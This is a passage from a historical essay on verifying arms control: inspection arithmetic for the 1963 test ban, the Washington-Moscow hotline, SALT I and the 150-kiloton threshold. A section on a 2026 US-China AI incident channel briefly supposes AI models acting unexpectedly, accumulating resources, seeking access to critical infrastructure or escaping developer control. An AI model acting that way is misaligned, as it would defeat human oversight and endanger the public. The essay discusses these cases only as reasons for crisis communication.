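where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that miss every test. With 45 unidentified events and three secret tests, seven inspections miss all three about 59 per cent of the time, so the chance of visiting one is about 41 per cent. With three inspections it is 19 per cent.

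Inspectors would do better with evidence to guide them. Analysts could set aside very deep events and aftershocks as earthquakes. As Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev, an unexplained tremor in a region that rarely has earthquakes is highly suspicious. If such clues allowed analysts to correctly rule out 30 of the 45 events, the same number of visits would cover a much larger share of the remaining 15.

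| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting a test, all 45 events equally suspect | Chance after ruling out 30 events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 52% |
| 7 | 41% | 88% |
| 10 | 54% | 98% |
| 20 | 84% | 100% |

The figure of 30 is only an illustration, and a careful violator would try to keep it low by testing where earthquakes were common. Inspectors at a real test site could also miss the evidence. If they had an even chance of finding it, the random-choice figures would fall to about 22 per cent for seven inspections and 10 per cent for three.

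Inspectors would also have to choose which events to inspect during the year without knowing what would happen later. Foster told the Soviet diplomats that the United States would have to keep one of three inspections in reserve almost until the end of the year, leaving two for the rest of it. Two random visits would have only a 13 per cent chance of reaching one of the three tests. The difference between three and seven inspections therefore mattered, but arithmetic alone cannot show that seven is the right number, because a government has to decide what chance of exposure would be enough to deter a rival.

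### The Kremlin meeting of 15 July 1963

Khrushchev ended the argument over how many inspections to allow by withdrawing his offer at the opening session in Moscow. He still wanted a ban on all tests, which he thought national instruments and a few unmanned "black box" stations could verify, but he would not accept even one inspection. By Harriman's account, Khrushchev called the question outdated and said the two sides would only repeat themselves if they reopened it. He was ready to sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

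Harriman passed on Kennedy's assurance that the United States did not intend to use inspections for espionage. Khrushchev said this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room. Khrushchev answered that he knew what cats were like, and that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

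Hailsham joined Harriman in proposing that scientists from the three countries discuss their differences over identifying tremors. Khrushchev saw no need, since the three-environment ban did not depend on settling them. Harriman did not press him, and said the United States would accept the narrower ban as a first step towards a complete one.

Later in the meeting Khrushchev revived a Soviet proposal for control posts at railway junctions, ports, airfields and major roads, where each side's inspectors could watch for troops massing for a surprise attack. He said he would accept Western inspectors there in return for Soviet ones in the West, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket objection to foreigners. Harriman asked whether the scheme would include missile bases, and Khrushchev said no.

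### What Khrushchev was protecting

After long conversations with Khrushchev in July 1962, Ambassador Thompson reported in a cable, which the Office of the Historian reproduces, that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the West wanted to locate Soviet missiles. Thompson thought that hiding Soviet weakness probably mattered more to him. Khrushchev later confirmed much of this in his memoirs. If Moscow had admitted inspectors, he wrote in a passage that Burr and Montford quote, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

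Some of what he said at the time suggests otherwise. He told Thompson that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans already knew where they were. If he believed that, inspectors looking for a nuclear test in a remote valley could have added little to what the Americans knew. But he also mentioned photographs that showed airfields and factories without revealing what the planes were for or what the factories made, and visitors on the ground might have learned more.

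American conduct gave him more reason for suspicion. Burr and Montford report that officials in the Eisenhower years saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society, apart from its use in detecting tests. Kennedy promised to keep the two purposes separate and offered safeguards for inspectors' travel. He also conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military site, and said only that the two governments could probably find a way to handle it.

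Allan Krass, in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a wider difference in outlook. American officials saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while Soviet officials saw foreigners who wanted to examine military activity before any disarmament as practically spies. Krass thought both sides were sincere. The Soviet outlook helps explain why the two sides began negotiations so far apart, but Soviet leaders held it throughout and still offered three inspections in 1960 and two or three in 1962.

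### American reasons for insisting on inspectors

The scientific doubt was real, and Harriman told Khrushchev in July 1963 that Kennedy's scientists had not changed their advice. The doubt was politically decisive because a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. During the Eisenhower years, Secretary of State Christian Herter would have accepted an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one without gaps.

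Other Americans had reasons to oppose a complete ban no matter how well it could be verified. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Kennedy to resume testing if 60 days of negotiation did not produce an agreement. That August a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent technical need for new tests, but the Chiefs disputed its premises and conclusions. In April 1963 the Chiefs argued that the United States could achieve or maintain nuclear superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments."

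Some civilians in the Pentagon also wanted to drop the idea of a comprehensive ban. According to a record of the planning before the Moscow talks, published by the Office of the Historian, one official favoured an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons as a "vehicle to get the government off the comprehensive test ban wicket." McNamara disagreed with the Chiefs and thought the country would be at greater risk without a test ban than with one. But Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs could have doomed a treaty by testifying against it in the Senate.

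### How far verification was a pretext

Daley points out that no technical expert derived either number, three or seven, from seismic data. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher finds that the assumptions about verification behind American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered agreement on significant limits. Because politicians decide what counts as adequate verification, an opponent of a ban can take a real uncertainty, such as the possibility of muffling a test in a cavity, and treat it as proof that no ban can work.

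The American position on verifying an atmospheric test ban changed quickly. Until 1961 the Western governments had held that even a partial ban needed some international machinery. On 3 September, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests with no international controls at all. According to Jacobson and Stein, the officials who drafted the offer meant it seriously, but they mainly wanted to embarrass the Soviet Union and did not expect it to accept. Western negotiators later asked for international machinery again and then dropped the demand, although American instruments had hardly changed in the meantime.

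The inspection quota for underground tests also looks partly like a bargaining position. When Foster credited better technology for the American reductions, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko replied that if the United States could halve its figure, the original could not have had a sound basis. Foster himself doubted that the quota followed exactly from technical factors, and acknowledged that political judgments influenced it. But if the United States had wanted only an excuse to keep testing, it would have had little reason to go from 20 inspections to seven and consider five, because Khrushchev might have accepted.

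Later American policy gives stronger grounds for suspicion. Muskie (1973) placed in the Congressional Record a 1971 Senate staff report which found that the American position on inspection had not changed since 1963, despite enormous advances in seismology. Muskie thought that inspectors were by then useful only for explosions between about one and a few kilotons. Instruments would not detect smaller explosions, so nobody would know where to send a team, and they could identify larger ones without inspectors' help. By 1971, therefore, the demand for inspectors was probably protecting the American testing programme at least as much as guarding against Soviet cheating. This is weaker evidence about 1963, when inspectors would have helped across a much wider range of yields.

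Kennedy probably wanted a complete ban and would have signed one with five to seven effective inspections. It is much less certain that the Senate would have consented, but Khrushchev refused, so Kennedy never had to find out. Leaving out underground tests also gave the Joint Chiefs a reason to accept the treaty, because the weapons laboratories could go on working. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) notes that Soviet negotiators had turned down the Western draft of August 1962 because it would let weapons development continue underground.

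### When proof of compliance gives away secrets

The problem illustrated by Khrushchev's cat also affects arms control beyond test bans. Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop, and a state can reassure a suspicious rival by letting in enough inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse because the inspectors would also see things that would help the rival in a war. An agreement has to make cheating visible enough to deter it, without giving the monitoring state a military advantage that it would be tempted to exploit.

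They turn this into a model in which one state might secretly arm and another watches it. With the cheater's gain written as a single letter, an agreement without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state's own intelligence detects a round that fails. S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement. G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after getting caught, c is the cost of trying, and δ is a discount for later benefits. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

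If λ is one in ten and τ is three in four, a cheater loses the benefits of the agreement with a probability of 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9, or about 78 per cent. If τ falls to one in ten, the probability falls to 19 per cent, and the agreement has to be worth about four times as much to deter the same cheater. Inspectors raise τ, but they may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. The two states can agree on inspections if that effect is small, but if it is large, no amount of inspection will satisfy both, and they can limit only what each can already observe from outside.

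The 1963 treaty fits this well. With American instruments, τ was fairly high for most atmospheric tests but low for small underground ones, and Khrushchev thought inspectors would expose his missiles and his weakness. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a top secret 1963 paper, written for the American disarmament agency, that took the same view of Soviet motives. It ranked the fear of revealing targets first and a dislike of any authority on Soviet territory that the leadership did not control second. Khrushchev was willing to admit inspectors to railway junctions but not missile bases, which also suggests that he cared about what they would see.

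In the model, a state that succeeds in arming reveals its new strength at once to use it in bargaining. This assumption suits the test ban poorly, because a government that had improved a warhead through secret tests might well say nothing. Detecting the tests themselves would therefore matter even more than the formula implies.

Coe and Vaynman also disagree with Gallagher about domestic politics. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the other side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. That describes the Republican senators better than the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep testing in any case. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can make arms control possible.

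The theory explains why the Soviet limit on inspections was low better than it explains why the limit fell from three to none. Three visits a year would have exposed nearly half as much territory as seven, and Khrushchev had been willing to accept that in December 1962. Nothing in the record suggests that Soviet secrets had become more valuable by July. He had described the offer as a concession to get an agreement, and the Americans had asked for more. Once he had decided to accept a ban in three environments, he could have an agreement without allowing any inspections.

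## Communication links, which need no verification

Khrushchev's diplomats signed the hotline agreement less than a month before he withdrew his offer of inspections. The agreement required no inspections, satellites or seismometers, because if one government let the line stop working, the other would notice within hours.

### How the hotline worked

According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, both governments had proposed better communication between leaders before the Cuban crisis. The United States included the idea in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962. The Soviet Union added a similar proposal to its own draft in July, but only as part of its whole disarmament programme. On 12 December, after the crisis, an American working paper suggested that governments could adopt such measures separately. The two sides signed the hot line agreement six months later, and the line carried its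 first test messages on 30 August 1963. Crypto Museum, a Dutch collection of cipher equipment, says the line started on 13 July, but a Soviet press photograph dated 17 July shows technicians still preparing the equipment in Moscow.

The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. The link carried only text, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to work. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Each government sent four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet to the other, free of charge and with a year's supply of spare parts.

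The annex to the agreement, in FAS's copy, also provided for encoding machines and the tapes that held their keys. The sending machine combined each character of a message with a random character from a tape, and the receiving machine reversed the step with an identical tape. In binary digits,

c = m ⊕ k and m = c ⊕ k

where m is the message, k is the key on the tape, c is what travels along the wire, and ⊕ means adding each pair of digits without carrying. If the key is random, secret and never reused, an eavesdropper learns only the length of the message, because for every possible message of that length some key would have produced the same c. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send, and the other collected its copies through its embassy. The machines were a commercial Norwegian design. Since the security lay entirely in the tapes, neither government had to show the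 other how it protected its own secret traffic.

Operators tested the Washington-Moscow line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer with a plough each later cut the cable. Even if nobody had reported these breaks, operators would have discovered them when the next test message failed to arrive.

A government also had little reason to break its promise, since if it cut the line it would lose the link too. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating was almost certain to be detected and would have gained a government almost nothing.

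### What a working line cannot show

Test messages showed that each government was keeping the link running. The memorandum also required each government to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but the sender could judge whether this had happened only from the reply. Neither government promised to reply or to tell the truth.

A message can reach a country without reaching the people who need it. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin turned to the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear response.

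Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States used it to prevent the Soviets from misreading the movements of its Mediterranean fleet, according to FAS. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty on 8 June, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that aircraft from the carrier Saratoga were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Kosygin did not have to rely on Johnson's word alone. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Washington moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline carried both the reassurance and the threat reliably, but each leader needed other evidence to decide whether the other meant what he said.

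Washington's lines to Beijing have a poorer record. The American law and national security publication Lawfare describes two publicly known links, a hotline established in 1998 and a military telephone link added in 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry declined the call and later explained that Washington had not created the right atmosphere to talk. American officials knew at once that nobody would talk to them, but this did not calm the dispute.

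### Warnings of accidents and rules at sea

During the SALT negotiations, American and Soviet delegates drew up an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. The two governments signed it on 30 September 1971, together with a plan to add two satellite circuits to the hotline. The circuits did not come into service until January 1978.

Under the accident agreement, each government must give advance notice of missile launches that will pass beyond its territory in the other's direction. The other government's radars would probably detect such a launch, so it would know if no notice had been given. Each must also report at once any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. This is harder to verify, because if a government kept quiet about an accident inside a closed base, its rival might never learn of it. Each government also promised to maintain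 and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It covered conduct that the other side was usually present to see. American and Soviet ships had followed each other at close range for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. It also requires ships on surveillance to keep a safe distance, and both navies to announce dangerous exercises in advance. A captain could see a gun turning towards his ship and photograph it, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

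Incidents still occurred even when both sides could see what happened. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea. Both governments knew what had happened, but they argued over whether the American ships had a right to be there.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving AI. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited the White House, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of such incidents (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

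The two governments instead published nearly identical statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. In both, they announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

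Little is publicly known about how the channel will work. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described it on 10 November as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have settled these details in private, but the 1963 negotiators published theirs, including the arrangements for spare parts.

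Lawfare gives examples of when the United States and China might need an AI hotline. The American military might want to tell the Chinese that one of its AI systems was doing something unintended. Or China might learn that a model from a third country was accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to reach systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments could then have only minutes to respond together.

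The AI channel has no public definition of a serious incident, which matters more than it would have for the hotline. In December 1962 American negotiators saw no need to list every situation in which leaders might use the hotline, because leaders could send a message whenever they wanted. The AI channel is meant for warnings, like the 1971 accident agreement, which listed the events that called for one. Without such a list, a government that stays silent about an incident may not be breaking any promise.

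Even with a list, a government could not easily tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened. American radar could spot an unannounced Soviet missile, but an AI model that escaped its developers' control inside a data centre might leave no trace abroad until it attacked something there. Even the host government might not know unless the company told it. Regular test messages could confirm that the channel worked, but not that either government was reporting what it should.

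Lonergan points out that the channel has no verification or enforcement and would not restrain AI development in either country. She therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. It was probably easier to agree on because it set no limits. Trump accepted the channel while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

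Keeping such a channel in use may be harder than setting it up. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. In their view, such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some value in attending. The maritime talks had a narrow subject, yet China called them off in August 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

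### Promises of human control

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Two years later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding about AI in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described this understanding in a television interview on 20 November 2026.

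He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would include a drone's choice of target. He then spoke of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation", which might not include that choice. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

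No outsider can check either promise. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the rules for ordering a launch, which are in the procedures and software of a command system that governments guard closely. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. The outside world heard little about it until the American researcher Bruce Blair described it in 1993.

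Inspectors would not solve the problem even if a government admitted them. They might watch an officer approve a strike and still be unable to tell whether he had weighed the decision or accepted a machine's recommendation in a few seconds. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left. Other countries would certainly detect a nuclear attack, but they might never find out whether a human had chosen to launch it.

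Leaders make these promises partly because they expect to keep them for their own reasons. No head of government would gain much from letting a machine start a nuclear war. China warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan cites, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. If both governments would keep humans in charge whatever the other did, verification matters little. This reasoning is weaker for conventional weapons, where a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. The 2026 understanding, at least in its broadest wording, also covers those weapons.

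Such statements also bring political credit and require little in return. Bessent counted the understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it. This was a fairly safe claim, since nothing he described would limit the models, chips or data centres on which that race depends.

Getting a government to sign can still be difficult. Chinese officials have often suspected that American proposals to reduce risk were attempts to hold China back, and Russia has resisted similar language on nuclear weapons in multilateral forums. Both would have had less reason to object if they thought the words would have no effect.

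Some supporters, including Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, hope that modest promises will lead to larger ones. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he argues that nothing can replace direct talks between governments, even if they begin modestly. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks and crisis channels because they would not constrain American AI development. But it warns against letting them lead to enforceable limits, which the institute fears rivals would use to catch up with the United States. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the 1972 convention banning biological weapons also began with talks.

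## What treaties limited to national technical means left free

The negotiations that led to the 1971 accident agreement also produced limits on weapons. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, intensive research had sought ways to verify such limits without access to the other side's territory. Both governments already monitored each other by satellite, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for doing so.

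### Rules for national technical means

Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement prohibit interference with each side's instruments, such as blinding a satellite, and deliberate concealment, such as covering a new missile silo. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), the rule against concealment does not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." A shipyard that already worked on submarines under a roof could keep the roof. On 20 May the American delegation stressed that Article V applied to the fitting out and berthing of submarines, but this was a unilateral statement. The rule also covers only concealment that hinders verification of the agreement's own limits, so a government could still hide whatever the agreement did not limit, including the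 number of warheads on a missile.

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where each government could raise doubts about the other's conduct. The 1963 treaty had no such body. The negotiators also exempted their own instruments from one of the treaty's limits. An agreed statement in the Aerospace Corporation's copy restricts large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can guide missile defences. Outside the permitted sites, such a radar has to satisfy

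mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres) ≤ 3 million

so one with an antenna of 1,000 square metres could emit an average of no more than 3 kilowatts. The limit does not apply to radars that track objects in space or serve as national technical means, which left the two sides room to argue about what a particular radar was for.

### Counting launchers

The Interim Agreement limits launchers, which are silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. A silo is a deep shaft that takes a long time to build and cannot be moved, so a satellite that passes over regularly will photograph its construction. Missiles can be hidden in a warehouse, and a satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

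| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers at signing, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A government could go above its base level at sea only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. An official Department of Defense history attributes the higher Soviet numbers to the American lead in technology, which included more warheads.

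The negotiators tried to control missile size by limiting silo size. Article II forbids converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, and a common understanding limits any increase in silo dimensions to 10 to 15 per cent. That allowance was still fairly generous, since making a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper would increase its volume by about half (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The two delegations never agreed on what a heavy missile was, so the Americans had to issue their own definition.

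Difficulty of verification could also be a reason to seek a ban, as it was for the United States with land-mobile missiles. A ban is easier to check than a ceiling, since one photograph of a mobile launcher proves a violation, while checking a ceiling requires a complete count. The Soviet delegation replied that neither side had such missiles. On 20 May, six days before the signing, the Americans withdrew the proposal "in the interest of concluding the Interim Agreement" and said that they would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The date of the summit probably influenced the withdrawal more than the limits of satellites did.

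Difficulty of detection does not explain the omission of bombers either. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* lists them among the weapons the agreement left unrestricted, though they are large and stand in the open on airfields. Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, count 457 American and 157 Soviet strategic bombers at the end of 1972, so the United States had a lead to protect.

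Stored missiles fit the explanation better. Norris and Cochran cite a Defense Department claim that the Soviet Union had stocked extra missiles and could reload some of its silos, although they thought it unlikely to do so during a nuclear war. The two governments returned to this gap in 1979 with Article IV of the SALT II treaty, which restricts surplus missiles at launch sites (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

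### More warheads on the same launchers

The most important omission was the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The American Minuteman III carried up to three warheads and the submarine-launched Poseidon up to ten. Some versions of the Soviet SS-18 also carried up to ten.

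The table adds Norris and Cochran's figures for land-based and submarine-launched missiles and leaves out bombers.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1981 | 1,590 | 7,120 | 2,436 | 7,728 |
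| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 2,378 | 9,292 |

The Interim Agreement was to last five years. Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1977, the United States added nearly 3,000 missile warheads without adding a launcher. Over the same period, the Soviet Union increased its launchers by 17 per cent and its missile warheads by 83 per cent. Most of the Soviet warhead growth came later, and by 1985 the Soviet Union had more than four and a half times as many missile warheads as in 1972. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes this increase as central to Soviet modernisation but disputes the American fear that it had left the United States open to a disarming attack.

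These counts are estimates and are probably somewhat high, because Norris and Cochran generally assume that each missile carried its full load. The Defense Department's published figures, which include bombers, are lower for both countries but follow the same trend. From mid-1972 to January 1981, they rose from 5,700 to 9,000 for the United States and from 2,500 to 7,000 for the Soviet Union.

MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo and every pair succeeds. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. With three warheads per missile, two missiles destroy three, and with ten, one missile destroys five. A government that feared such an attack would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

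Satellites could not count the warheads on a missile, but for a time the two governments could have restricted MIRVs without inspectors. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, explains that instruments outside a country could detect its flight tests, in which the warheads separate. Once the country had tested the system enough to deploy it, its rival could no longer tell a missile with several warheads from one with a single warhead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that even a ban on flight tests would need on-site inspection, although evidence suggested that satellites could monitor compliance.

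The chance to stop MIRVs at the testing stage did not last long. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told the president that a moratorium would tie his hands. By June the United States had conducted seven MIRV tests of the Minuteman and planned 21 more within a year. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* records that the Joint Chiefs considered the more comprehensive options for the talks militarily unacceptable. Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs to preserve an American advantage, so the limits of national technical means explain only part of why MIRVs were left unrestricted.

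In the summer of 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, warned that when negotiators leave weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." Three years later Kissinger presented much the same outcome to senators as a benefit. He said the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States was ahead, and that he expected the American lead in warheads to last as long as the agreement did.

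Kissinger was right about the five years, but by 1981 the Soviet Union had more missile warheads than the United States. With bombers included, Norris and Cochran still put the United States ahead in every year to 1989. Kissinger's confidence had faded by October 1974, when he warned President Gerald Ford that equal numerical limits could bring "a massive technological arms race in unrestrained characteristics, such as MIRVs" (*NSC Meeting, 10/18/1974*). A briefing paper from early 1975, held by the Ford Library, still listed the verification of MIRV limits first among the issues for American officials to settle.

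### The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests

In 1974 the two governments returned to the question of limiting underground tests. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history from the 1980s, says that Nixon and Brezhnev wanted something to sign at a summit that summer and could not finish SALT II in time. Nixon, weakened by Watergate, also wanted to show that he was still in control of foreign policy. A high limit on the size of underground tests would cause few verification problems and let the weapons laboratories keep working. A 1976 White House explanation, in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, says that the governments looked for partial restrictions because of the long impasse over on-site inspection.

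Delegations drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. According to a second-hand account from William Hyland, Kissinger's former deputy, the American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200, but Kissinger then decided this was still too high. Nixon proposed 150 at the summit, and Brezhnev accepted over Gromyko's objections. If Hyland was right, the leaders reached 150 by bargaining, rather than by calculating it from what seismometers could measure.

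The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit would have ruled out 18 Soviet tests and, by press counts, seven American ones from 1969 to 1973. By then both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, so neither gave up much. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. They left nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes to a later agreement because the negotiators had no time to work out the rules before the summit.

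An explosion near 150 kilotons at a known test site is easy to detect and identify. To enforce a limit on yield, however, each government also had to measure the size of the other's tests. Seismologists estimate it from a relation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude that seismometers record, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that the analyst has to fit to explosions of known yield. The value of a depends on the rock around the explosion and on the wider geology of the region. If an analyst's value is too low by Δ, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(Δ/b). With illustrative values of 0.3 for Δ and 0.75 for b, a 100-kiloton explosion would appear to be about 250 kilotons.

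The two governments planned to reduce this error by exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty* requires each side to give the boundaries of its test sites and to hold all its weapon tests inside them. Each side must also report the density, porosity and water saturation of the rock in every testing area, the depth of the water table and the speed of seismic waves through the rock. For each geologically distinct area, it must give the yield, time, depth and location of two past tests so that the other side can calibrate its instruments. The yields of these tests must be as close as possible to 150 kilotons and no less than 15. National technical means would thus depend partly on data supplied by the country being monitored.

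The governments were to exchange most of the calibration data when they ratified the treaty, but the United States put off ratification for years. American analysts therefore estimated the size of Soviet tests largely from experience in Nevada. Most seismologists thought that explosions there produced weaker seismic waves than equal explosions at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site. If so, the estimates were too high, but nobody could say by exactly how much without reliable calibration data.

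In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit. The Soviet government denied the charge, and several American scientists publicly questioned it. The treaty's negotiators had expected some uncertainty and had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Reagan's administration argued that the data exchange would not have settled the matter and asked for better verification, but the Soviet government refused to renegotiate. The United States ratified the treaty only on 11 December 1990, after the two countries had turned to inspection and conducted joint verification experiments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

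The Eisenhower administration's draft treaty of early 1960 would have avoided this dispute by setting the threshold for underground tests at a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Seismometers measure magnitude directly, so nobody would have had to convert it into a yield. A country could have tested larger bombs in rock that transmits seismic waves poorly, but its rival would have known whether it was complying.

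### Testing and fallout after 1963

The treaty of 1963 also left room for a great deal of activity. The Soviet Union had held only two underground tests before it and held nearly 500 afterwards. The United States had held a little over 100 and held roughly 700 more before it stopped in 1992. Much of this was government policy from the start. The National Academies' history lists four safeguards that the Joint Chiefs proposed, and which Kennedy's administration formally accepted to win their support:

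- a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- the maintenance of strong weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of verification

Only the last concerned Soviet compliance. The others committed the United States to do as much as the treaty allowed and to prepare for its collapse.

Weapons designers could not move all their work underground. In 1962 the American Starfish test, an explosion of about a megaton 400 km above the Pacific, damaged satellites at great distances. Researchers could not reproduce such effects underground, and two decades later uncertainty about them still made it harder to design missile defences and to judge how well communications would survive a nuclear war. The treaty also ended full-scale tests of what a blast in the air would do to missile silos, and displays such as the 57-megaton Soviet explosion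 of 1961.

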